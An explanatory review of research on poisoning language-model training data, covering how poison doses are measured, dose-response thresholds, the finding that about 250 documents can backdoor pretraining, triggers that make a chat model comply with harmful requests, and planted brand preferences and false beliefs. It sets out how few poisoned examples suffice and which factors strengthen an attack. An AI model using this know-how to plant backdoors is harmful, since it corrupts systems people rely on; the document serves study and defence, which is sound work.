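# How much poisoned training data it takes before a language model expresses a planted preference

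## What counts as a dose, a preference and a threshold

Data poisoning means altering part of a model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. A poisoned language model might write gibberish after a certain phrase, or slightly favour one brand of printer. The amount of poisoned data needed matters to attackers, who have to get it into the training data, and to developers, who have to decide how small an amount is worth worrying about.

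Published doses vary widely. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning, reports effects from ten poisoned examples. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or 100 million tokens. Part of this gap is a real difference in dose, and part arises because the experiments count different things.

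### Where poison can enter

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on a far smaller set of prompts paired with example answers, so that it follows instructions. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model is trained to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Recent recipes add reinforcement learning at the end. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) adapts one such recipe, from the open model OLMo-3, and puts poison only into pretraining. A behaviour planted there has to persist through several rounds of clean training to reach users.

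Pretraining data is vulnerable because anyone can write on the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied public comment sections. It used simulations, without posting on live sites, to estimate that an attempt on a randomly chosen page would reach a training set about 0.13% of the time. For fine-tuning, developers often buy example answers from outside contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) identifies these contractors as a possible source of poisoned data, but notes that the practicality of such an attack is less well studied. Preference training can be poisoned through the feedback that ordinary users give on a chatbot's answers, as *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes.

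### Triggered behaviours and always-on preferences

A triggered behaviour, or backdoor, appears only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced a model that often answers in German when the prompt contains the name Michael and answers in English otherwise.

An always-on preference has no trigger and is meant to show on ordinary prompts. One aim Zhang and colleagues describe is to make a model rate HP printers above Epson printers, no matter who asks.

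Triggered and always-on preferences need different comparisons. A model with a trigger can serve as its own control, because a researcher can ask the same question with and without the trigger. In the German experiment, the rate on prompts without the name Michael stayed at 0%, so even a few German answers to prompts with the name would have been evidence that the poison had worked. An always-on preference has no trigger to remove, so the researcher needs a clean control, a second model with the same training minus the poison. The researcher also has to allow for the baseline preference, which is how strongly the model favoured the target before the poisoning.

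That baseline is rarely neutral. Graf and colleagues tested pairs of rivals such as Citroën and Renault. Their largest clean model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), favoured the side the poison was meant to promote in 52.5% of comparisons. With 0.001% of its pretraining tokens poisoned, the figure was 63.7%. The poison therefore added about 11 points, though measuring from 50% would put the effect at nearly 14. In their smallest model the clean figure was 55.3% and the poisoned one 58.3%, so 5.3 of the 8.3 points above 50% were present without any poison.

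Comparing a poisoned model with the same model before poisoning can also mislead. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on false statements about capital cities, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 4.39 percentage points. But a control model given the same training with the true capitals lost almost as much. The remaining 0.31 points, which could be due to the falsehoods, are well within chance. In another experiment, they trained a second model on true statements with a new seed, which sets a run's random starting point and data order, to measure how much two clean models differ by chance.

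### Four ways to count the same poison

In a hypothetical fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 200 praise a made-up coffee brand, so the poison count is 200. The clean examples average 200 tokens and the poisoned ones 50. The poisoned fraction is therefore 2% of examples but only about 0.5% of tokens. Training often makes several passes through a set, called epochs. After five epochs the model has trained on poisoned examples 1,000 times, while the poison count and both fractions stay the same.

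| Version of the coffee dataset | Poison count | Fraction of examples | Fraction of tokens | Poisoned examples met in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described, one epoch | 200 | 2% | 0.5% | 200 |
| Five epochs | 200 | 2% | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| Poisoned examples of 800 tokens | 200 | 2% | 7.5% | 200 |
| 10,000 more clean examples | 200 | 1% | 0.25% | 200 |

Real experiments also rank differently depending on whether the dose is measured as a count or a fraction. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for their purpose. At about 1,680 tokens each, those documents hold 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for their 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for their 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on over twenty times as much text. The ten poisoned examples in *PoisonForge* are a twenty-fifth as many, but they make up 1% of its training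 set. That fraction is some 6,000 times the one for the 13-billion-parameter model, although it is measured in examples rather than tokens.

Training for multiple epochs widens the gap further. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents through pretraining, where the model saw each one once. Clarke and colleagues trained for ten epochs, so 5,000 poisoned examples meant 50,000 exposures. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that the number of training iterations correlates very strongly with the strength of the poison, and suggests stopping training early as a defence. We can't tell from a count or fraction alone whether five passes over 200 examples have the same effect as one pass over 1,000 different ones.

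### The dose-response curve and its two thresholds

The expression rate is the share of sampled responses, or of prompts, on which the planted behaviour appears. A dose-response curve plots this rate against the dose. In its familiar shape, the curve is flat near the baseline, then climbs steeply and levels off.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an unusually fine-grained test of a triggered behaviour in a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model). The test covered every number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, with three training seeds each. The mean success rate was 31% at 15 examples, 56% at 19, 73% at 20, 79% at 21, 69% at 22 and 92% at 23.

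The expression threshold is the lowest dose at which the expression rate passes a level fixed in advance. On this curve, the threshold is 19 examples for a 50% level and 23 for a 90% level. A 70% level is harder to interpret because the rate passes 70% at 20 examples but drops back below it at 22. The dip is probably chance, because the three runs at 22 varied more than those at any other dose, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Still, a researcher who had tested only 15, 19 and 22 examples would have drawn a smooth curve and placed the threshold somewhere else.

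The detection threshold is the lowest dose at which a given test can distinguish the poisoned model from a clean control, so it depends on the test as much as on the model. In the same sweep, accuracy on clean inputs stayed between about 94% and 97% for every count from 15 to 23, with no steady decline. A test that used only clean inputs would have found little evidence of the poisoning, even at counts where the trigger worked nine times in ten.

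A sensitive test can also detect a change at a dose far below the threshold at which the behaviour appears. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with varying shares of insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, then checked for malicious answers to unrelated questions. These answers appeared once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. An internal feature linked to toxic characters was already clearly more active at 5%, where the sampled answers still scored zero. Outsiders usually cannot run this test because it requires access to the model's internals.

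A model can reach the expression threshold without a researcher noticing. If the threshold is 1% of answers expressing the planted preference, a researcher who samples 50 answers from a model exactly at that rate will, about 60% of the time, see none that express it.

Both thresholds also depend on what counts as a planted answer. For gibberish, researchers use perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a judging model gives to the average token. Zhang and colleagues report the share of responses with a perplexity over 100, whereas Souly and colleagues call an attack successful when the trigger raises average perplexity by more than 50. *LLM Hypnosis* uses a judge model to score each answer from 0 to 1. It labels a score of 0.25 "subtle influence" but counts only scores of 0.4 and above towards the success rate, so an answer that shows some influence can still count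 as a failure.

How often a model appears to express a preference depends heavily on the wording of the question and the list of accepted answers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ask 50 variants of "Name your favourite ..." and score the answers by two rules. When the target is Catholicism, the strict rule accepts only that word, while the loose rule also accepts Christianity and Eastern Orthodoxy. A model that always answered "Christianity" would score 0% under the strict rule and 100% under the loose one. Neither rule would detect a preference that appears only in long essays about history, because none of the 50 prompts is a request for such an essay.

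### Learned but not expressed

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and a separate procedure picks one. Suppose a clean model, asked to recommend a good coffee, gives Brand A a probability of 90% and Brand B 0.1%, and poisoning changes these to 70% and 25%. If the software always picks the most likely token, the poisoned model recommends Brand A every time, so the expression rate for Brand B is zero even though Brand B has become 250 times more probable. If the software instead picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the same poisoned model recommends Brand B in a quarter of its answers.

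Tian and Rizoiu measured a shift of this kind. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 500 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals. In 15 of 33 cases the true capital still ranked first, so a right-or-wrong test would have marked the model correct. But in those cases the false capital's margin over the true one had risen from −18.4 to −0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token. The true capital had been about a hundred million times as probable per token as the false one, and was now about 1.16 times as probable. In the cases that failed the test, the margin rose from −16.4 to +0.30. The margin changed slightly more in the cases that passed, but they still passed because the true capital had started further ahead.

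Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that researchers should check sampled text as well as probabilities. Their score compares two named capitals, so it does not measure the probability that the model will write the false one. In three model families, some written answers asserted the falsehood even though the true capital had scored higher. They found no cases of the reverse.

In the brand experiments, Zhang and colleagues, and later Graf and colleagues, score a preference by checking which of two ready-made answers the model gives a higher probability. The 63.7% in tests like Citroën against Renault is therefore the share of comparisons in which the favoured brand's answer was more probable. The share of conversations in which the model would recommend that brand could be higher or lower.

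A learned preference may also be detectable when nobody has asked about it. *Diff Mining*, a method for finding what fine-tuning taught a model, compares the fine-tuned model's raw token scores with the original model's and picks out the tokens that training made more or less likely. It can do this even on text unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning.

### Count, fraction, or the clean data around the poison

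The last row of the table shows the coffee dataset with 10,000 clean examples added. If the expression rate depends on the number of poisoned examples, it should stay the same. If it depends on the poisoned fraction, it should fall. It could also rise, though that seems counterintuitive.

An experiment supports each prediction. Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the poisoning works. Draganov and colleagues found that the fraction mattered instead for an always-on liking for Catholicism, where 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues found that the same fraction could produce the planted behavior at a high rate in a large training set and at 0% in a small one. The deciding factor in that experiment was contrastive clean data, meaning clean examples of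 the same task and format as the poison but without its trigger or trait.

These findings do not directly contradict one another, because they involve different planted behaviours, models and stages of training. In a run with a fixed number of epochs, adding clean data also adds training steps, so a change in the rate could come from the extra training rather than the new mixture. Clarke and colleagues checked for this by training on the poisoned data alone for as many steps as their most diluted mixture received, and the model still never answered in German.

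## The experiment in which 250 documents were enough

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data comes from Souly and colleagues, a team drawn mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments on pretraining, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed fraction means more poisoned documents as models grow. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of those tokens would need about 7,100 documents of 1,680 tokens for the smaller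 model and about 155,000 for the larger one, so scale alone would give large models some protection.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger (a short made-up tag) and then random tokens. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the tag and write normally otherwise. The team chose gibberish partly because they could test for it during pretraining, whereas many other behaviours, such as writing insecure code, can only be measured after fine-tuning.

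In this design a larger model also gets more data, so the two effects could cancel out. The team therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which brought the total to eight combinations of model and dataset. Testing each combination with three poison counts gave 24 configurations, and training each configuration with three seeds gave 72 models.

The measure of success was perplexity. In exact terms, if a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity of the text is

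exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N),

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. For a text of two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a blind guess among four tokens at each step. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random text a high one. Souly and colleagues took 300 excerpts of ordinary text, let the model continue each one with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Without the trigger, perplexity was about 25 to 50 for the smallest model and mostly under 30 for the others, so the rise of 50 needed for success at least doubles it.

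The table divides the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents by the size of each Chinchilla-optimal dataset. The values in its last column are approximate because they come from the charts Anthropic published with the results.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | 250 documents as a fraction of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens | Perplexity rise late in training, 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
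| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 | 400–500 |

With 500 documents, all four models finished with a rise of between 355 and 460. Doubling the number of documents from 250 did not strengthen the attack on the three larger models. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size.

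A cutoff of 100 or 150 would have sorted the models the same way as the cutoff of 50. A rise in average perplexity doesn't measure the expression rate, though, because a rise of 240 could mean that every continuation was somewhat garbled, or that a minority were pure noise and the rest were fine.

### Somewhere between 100 and 250

The failures at 100 documents rule out the idea that poisoning requires a fixed fraction of the training data. 100 documents were too few for a model trained on 12 billion tokens, so at a fixed fraction, a model trained on 260 billion would need more than 2,100. It needed at most 250. The same argument works with model size held constant. 100 documents failed to poison the 600-million-parameter model even in the half-sized dataset of 6 billion tokens, so the double-sized dataset of 24 billion should have required more than 400, but 250 were enough there too. On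 this basis, UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* argues that poisoning could be more feasible than researchers had thought.

The three doses that Souly and colleagues tested place the threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. They call it "near-constant", and the experiment doesn't show that it is constant. The threshold could be 110 documents for the smallest model and 240 for the largest, and the results would be the same. Even a threshold that grew with the 0.3 power of the dataset size would just about fit.

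Tests during training narrow the range. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb at all four model sizes after 20 to 25% of training, when the models had trained on 100 to 125 of those documents. In the runs with 250, it began to climb after about 110 poisoned documents for the 2-billion-parameter model, roughly 140 to 150 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, and nearly 190 for the 600-million-parameter model. The largest model therefore needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, though it trained on over twenty times as much clean text. The runs with 100 documents may simply have ended a little too early.

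Clean text may dilute the effect of the poisoned documents. Three of the four models began to climb at a higher count in the 250-document runs, where each poisoned document came with twice as much clean text. With three seeds per configuration and values read off a chart, this difference could easily be chance.

Model size complicates the interpretation. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, and this could offset some of the dilution by extra clean text. Only the half-sized and double-sized datasets separate the effect of model size from that of dilution, and they cover a fourfold range of data on the two smallest models. Within that range, the amount of clean text made little visible difference. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in all three datasets, and the 2-billion-parameter model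 after about 100 to 200.

### Switching to German

Souly and colleagues also tested a more specific behaviour than gibberish, which only requires the model to stop making sense. In this test, the model learns to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Pretraining more models from scratch would have cost too much, so they used Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout training. They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model from about the halfway point, with poison in the data. They then measured a proper expression rate, the share of continuations after the trigger that switch language.

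In the main comparison, every run lasted 300 training steps of 1,024 examples each. The poisoned fraction varied from 0.1% to 5%, or roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned examples per run. A model trained on the 0.1% mixture must process fifty times as much data as one trained on the 5% mixture to reach the same number of poisoned examples. When the team plotted the expression rate against the number of poisoned examples processed so far, the runs largely fell on one curve.

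The amount of earlier clean training didn't matter much either. The team took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps into pretraining and trained each on batches containing only poisoned data, at the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights). All three switched language at a high rate after four batches, although the latest checkpoint had trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest.

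The poison also had little effect on ordinary performance. On each of eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

Besides the number of poisoned examples, their density within a batch also mattered. A model trains on one batch of examples at a time, and after each batch it takes a gradient step, which adjusts its weights based on the average error over the batch. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in each poisoned batch. The higher the percentage, the more poisoned examples the model needed before it switched language reliably.

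They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. At a density of 10%, about 1,000 poisoned examples are spread over ten batches and so contribute to ten steps. At 50%, they contribute to only two. Similar examples in one batch push the weights in much the same direction, and the model can't use some of them to correct what it got wrong on others.

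The number of poisoned steps can't be the whole explanation, because at higher densities the models needed slightly fewer steps but more examples. A step with more poison evidently has a larger effect, but not proportionally larger. Souly and colleagues leave the question open and expect it to matter little for real attacks, where poison would be thinly spread. In their own pretraining runs, 250 documents scattered over billions of tokens would almost all land in separate batches. The number of documents was then practically the same as the number of poisoned steps, so we can't tell from those runs which is decisive.

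Batch size makes a large difference in fine-tuning too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, trained small models to summarise code and planted a fixed false summary that appears when the code contains an extra line that does nothing. With ten poisoned examples among 10,000, the attack's average success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at a batch size of 32.

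The number of poisoned steps hardly changed, because ten examples spread over some 300 batches will nearly always land in ten different ones. The drop is therefore weaker support for the gradient-step hypothesis than it appears. Each poisoned example did, however, now share its step with 31 clean ones. Part of the drop may also just be undertraining, since larger batches meant fewer steps overall and the models' ordinary summaries got worse. Clarke and colleagues likewise report that the minimum poison count in their German experiment appears to depend on batch size.

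### A hundred times more clean data in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then tested fine-tuning, using a behaviour closer to what an attacker might want. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger follows them. The training sets contained harmless instructions with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. The team varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each setting five times.

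The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. To describe the relationship, the team searched for a simple formula that fitted the results, and arrived at

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. According to this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The poisoned fraction at the threshold drops from 1.7% to 0.02% of examples, while the count goes up by three. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well and that small changes to the data can produce a different one, so it would be risky to extend this one to much larger datasets.

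The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, so the harmless instructions were the only clean data that grew independently. The results show that adding unrelated clean data hardly weakens the poisoning, but not what would happen if a developer added thousands more refusals.

The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and got the same pattern, although the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They also planted the switch to German in it, and the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. At the largest size, they tested most numbers of poisoned examples only once.

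The learning rate had a much bigger effect than the clean data. In datasets of 1,000 examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20. A threshold of "about 50 examples" is therefore specific to one training recipe, and it could be several times higher or lower with different settings.

The order of the data also mattered. Llama learned the behaviour from 20 poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, but not from 20 at the end, after the harmless instructions. When the dataset had 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, so that less clean training came first, the model needed less poison at the end. The clean fine-tuning had made the behaviour harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. The result also contrasts with the Pythia checkpoints, where four times as much earlier training made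 no difference.

### Why clean data dilutes the poison so little

The likeliest explanation is that the clean data never contains the trigger. Training minimises an average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. With a poisoned fraction f, this average is

(1 − f) × (loss on clean data) + f × (loss on poisoned data).

If the poison praises one printer brand on ordinary prompts, the two parts conflict, because the clean data also contains opinions about printers. The best compromise then depends on f. But if the poison puts gibberish after a tag that occurs nowhere else, a sufficiently flexible model can minimise both parts at once by predicting gibberish after the tag and ordinary text as before. The best solution is then the same for any f above zero.

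That argument is about where training would end up if it ran long enough, but real training stops well before then. Clean text could still damage the planted rule by accident, since every training step on it changes weights that the rule may also use. Poisoned documents are on average about 48 million tokens apart in the 600-million-parameter model's data and about a billion tokens apart in the 13-billion-parameter model's data. The larger model learned the rule from the same number of documents, so it must have kept most of what it learned from each one until it reached the next.

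*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives a related mechanism in a much simpler setting. In that setting, a classifier that learns its own features learns to detect the trigger, while its accuracy on clean inputs barely changes.

If the rule is protected by its trigger's absence from the clean data, rarer triggers should work better. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this by building 96 triggers around words that occur in 0.1% to 1% of their training examples. Rarer words tended to have higher success rates, but the correlation was weak in two of the three models (−0.22 and −0.11) and moderate in the third (−0.40). They also tried six symbols that never occur in the clean data, and 17 of the 18 runs with these had above-average success rates. Both results are in the expected direction, but most of the variation among the word triggers must come from something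 other than rarity.

Clean data can also keep a model from learning material that it doesn't contradict. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters could recall almost none of the facts, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to improve only once they made up more than 30%.

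Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. Until the people in the biographies appear often enough, a small model lowers its loss more by using its parameters on web text than by memorising facts about them. The biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, whereas "write gibberish after this tag" is a single rule that needs very little capacity. A planted behaviour that required a lot of memorised detail might therefore be much more sensitive to dilution.

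The critical fraction in these experiments also falls as models get larger. In the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, the amount of data grows with model size, so a falling critical fraction could look like a constant number of poisoned documents. This is another reason to give more weight to the results from the half-sized and double-sized datasets than to the main comparison.

Even with a simple trigger, enough clean data can make a fixed number of poisoned examples ineffective. Wang, Yang and colleagues put 20 poisoned examples into datasets of increasing size. With their simplest trigger, the success rate in two of their models stayed above 60% for every dataset from 100,000 to 300,000 examples, but fell to between 2% and 3% in the full dataset of 454,451. Their third model never learned the rule from 20 examples at any of the sizes tested.

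Twenty examples may have been close to the threshold in that setup, where the dose-response curve is steep and a little dilution has a large effect. But the poisoned fraction predicts the behaviour no better than the number of poisoned examples does. When 0.01% of examples were poisoned, these two models showed no triggered behaviour after training on a dataset of 10,000, which contained one poisoned example, but did show it after training on a dataset of 200,000, which contained 20.

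### What happens after the poison stops

Souly and colleagues tested their models at the end of pretraining, which favours the poison. When 250 documents are scattered at random, the last one comes on average within the final 0.4% of training, so almost no training follows that could weaken their effect. A developer would normally continue with a good deal of clean training before release.

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until it switched to German nearly every time, then continued training it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The switching rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier batches, but not in a simple way, since the mixture whose effect faded fastest at first had more of its effect left than another mixture after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they draw no conclusion about what makes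 a planted behaviour last. In a separate run near the end of Pythia's pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the clean training lowered the rate by about the same amount.

Fine-tuning erased the behaviour more thoroughly. When all the poisoned examples came before the clean ones, Llama's compliance with triggered requests fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned ones it had seen.

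Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster still. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned the German-switching models on questions in German with answers in English. About 100 of these examples brought the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. This fits the explanation above, because these examples do oppose the planted behaviour and few are needed. The result probably overstates how well a developer would do in practice, since the team knew which behaviour to train against.

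Souly and colleagues describe the behaviours they tested as a narrow subset, and they don't claim that a behaviour planted with 250 documents would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for harder aims such as inserting flaws into code. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* has since tested a more complex behaviour with full clean post-training. In its single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the behaviour appeared on 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

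## Preferences and false beliefs planted in pretraining without a trigger

In the 250-document experiments, the trigger never appeared in clean text. But clean text can contradict a preference planted without a trigger, which suggests that the amount of poisoned data needed to plant one grows with the amount of clean text on its subject.

A simple case makes the argument exact. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a share s of the documents that answer it give the planted one. If the model gives the planted answer a probability p, its average loss on these documents is

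−s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = s. A fully trained model would therefore reproduce the proportions in its data. Clean text about other subjects doesn't appear in the formula, so what matters is the share of the subject that is poisoned, not the share of the whole corpus.

The poisoned share of a corpus can be much smaller than the poisoned share of its documents on one subject. If 10,000 documents in a corpus of a billion compare printer brands, adding 1,000 poisoned comparisons would poison 0.0001% of the corpus but 9% of the documents on that subject. If there were only 100 clean comparisons, the same 1,000 would make up 91% of the documents on the subject.

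### A hundred preferences in one model

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the condition they call belief manipulation, the poison favoured one side in each of 100 pairs. Fifty pairs were rival products, and fifty were factual comparisons in which the poison favoured the false claim, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. The team used GPT-4o to write 50 questions per pair and, for every question, an answer favouring each side. They put 40 of the questions into the pretraining data with the planted answer, as chats between a user and an assistant, and kept the other 10 for testing.

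The 100 pairs appear to have shared the poison budget of 0.1% of tokens, which would give each pair a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. At roughly 50 tokens per chat, the model would have trained on each of a pair's forty chats about 500 times.

The team tested the models after supervised fine-tuning and again after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. Each time, they measured the share of held-out questions on which the planted answer was more probable than the alternative, and compared it with the share for a clean control of the same size.

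The poisoned models favoured the planted side more than the controls did, for both products and facts, and the effect persisted through both rounds of training. Zhang and colleagues report the increase at each model size only in a bar chart, whose axis ends at 25 percentage points. They see no clear pattern across the five sizes. They looked only at sample answers before fine-tuning, so their results show that some of the preference survived but not how much fine-tuning removed.

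The same team found that an attack that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger had a lasting effect at 0.001% of tokens. Because pretraining is expensive, they tried lower doses only for this attack, their most potent, and tested preferences only at 0.1%. The results therefore don't show that a preference needs a hundred times as much poison. If the pairs shared the budget, each preference also received about as many tokens as the gibberish rule did at 0.001%.

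The strength of the effect differed much more clearly. With the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish in up to 100% of responses, whereas the preferences shifted by no more than about 25 points. But a trigger doesn't guarantee success. Zhang and colleagues also tried to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, this failed even before safety training, because the models couldn't reliably write a coherent answer to such requests.

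### Brand preferences at lower doses

Graf and colleagues repeated the preference test at three doses, with three of the same product pairs and a separate model for each pair. They trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest received 52 billion tokens and the smallest 2.6 billion. The table gives the increase over a clean control, in percentage points. The last column shows what remained of the effect at the highest dose after clean supervised fine-tuning.

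| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned tokens at 0.001% | Increase at 0.001% | Increase at 0.01% | Increase at 0.1% | At 0.1%, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

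When 0.001% of tokens are poisoned, the effect is nearly four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. But the fifteen results before fine-tuning fall close to a single curve when ordered by the absolute number of poisoned tokens. The increase is 3 points at 26,000 tokens, about 10 at 270,000, about 15 at a million, and between 17 and 21 from 2.6 million upwards. For example, the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% received nearly the same number of poisoned tokens, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points.

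This fits poorly with the idea of competition, because a larger sample of the web contains more clean text about Citroën and Renault, so a fixed amount of poison should have had less effect in it. Larger models learn faster, which could make up for the dilution, as it could with the 250 documents. One pair of results does fit the idea of competition, since about 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11.2. Training one model size on different amounts of text would separate the two effects, but Graf and colleagues didn't do this.

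Much of the clean text may also not compete with the poison. The poison consists of short endorsements, such as Citroën being the better choice for rural driving, and the test questions have the same form. Most pages that mention Citroën presumably never compare it with Renault. If only direct comparisons compete with the poison, the poison could already outweigh them at 0.001% of tokens.

The curve levels off when the models favour the planted side in 71% to 74% of comparisons. Clean text that contradicts the planted side probably doesn't cause this ceiling, since ten times as much poison raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.3 points. The models may not have generalised fully from the 40 training questions to the 20 held-out ones.

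Fine-tuning removed most of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the remaining shift barely depended on the dose. It was 2.3 points with 0.001% of tokens poisoned and 2.6 points with 0.1%. With 20 test questions per brand pair, effects this small are hard to tell from chance.

The fine-tuning data probably contained little or nothing about Citroën and Renault, so competing text about them can't easily explain why the planted preference faded. Zhang and colleagues report that preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, which seems to conflict with Graf and colleagues' finding that the preference nearly disappeared at 1.3 billion. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, and neither tested whether that explains the different results.

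### A dose measured as a share of the subject

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tried to overwrite facts that models had already learned. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 facts. Each fact had a true answer and a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. The statements came in several styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts.

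The poison ratio in this experiment is the share of training statements that give the false answer. At a ratio of 0.1, the model trained on nine true statements for every false one. Because the training set contained only statements about the chosen facts, this is not equivalent to poisoning 10% of all documents in a web corpus, and the ratio can't be compared with the 0.1% used by Zhang and colleagues.

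The table shows the final results. The margin is the model's raw score for the first token of the true answer minus its score for the first token of the false one, averaged over the 52 facts. The last column gives the margin for a model that exactly reproduced the proportions in its training data.

| Poison ratio | Responses giving the false answer, all model sizes | Average margin, 3-billion model | Margin if the model matched the data |
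|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 0.5 | 27–33% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | over 55% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 1.0 | over 55%, up to about 64% | −7.3 | no finite value |

Churina and colleagues state in their abstract that ratios of 50–100% flip over 55% of responses, but in their results a 50% ratio flips only about half that many.

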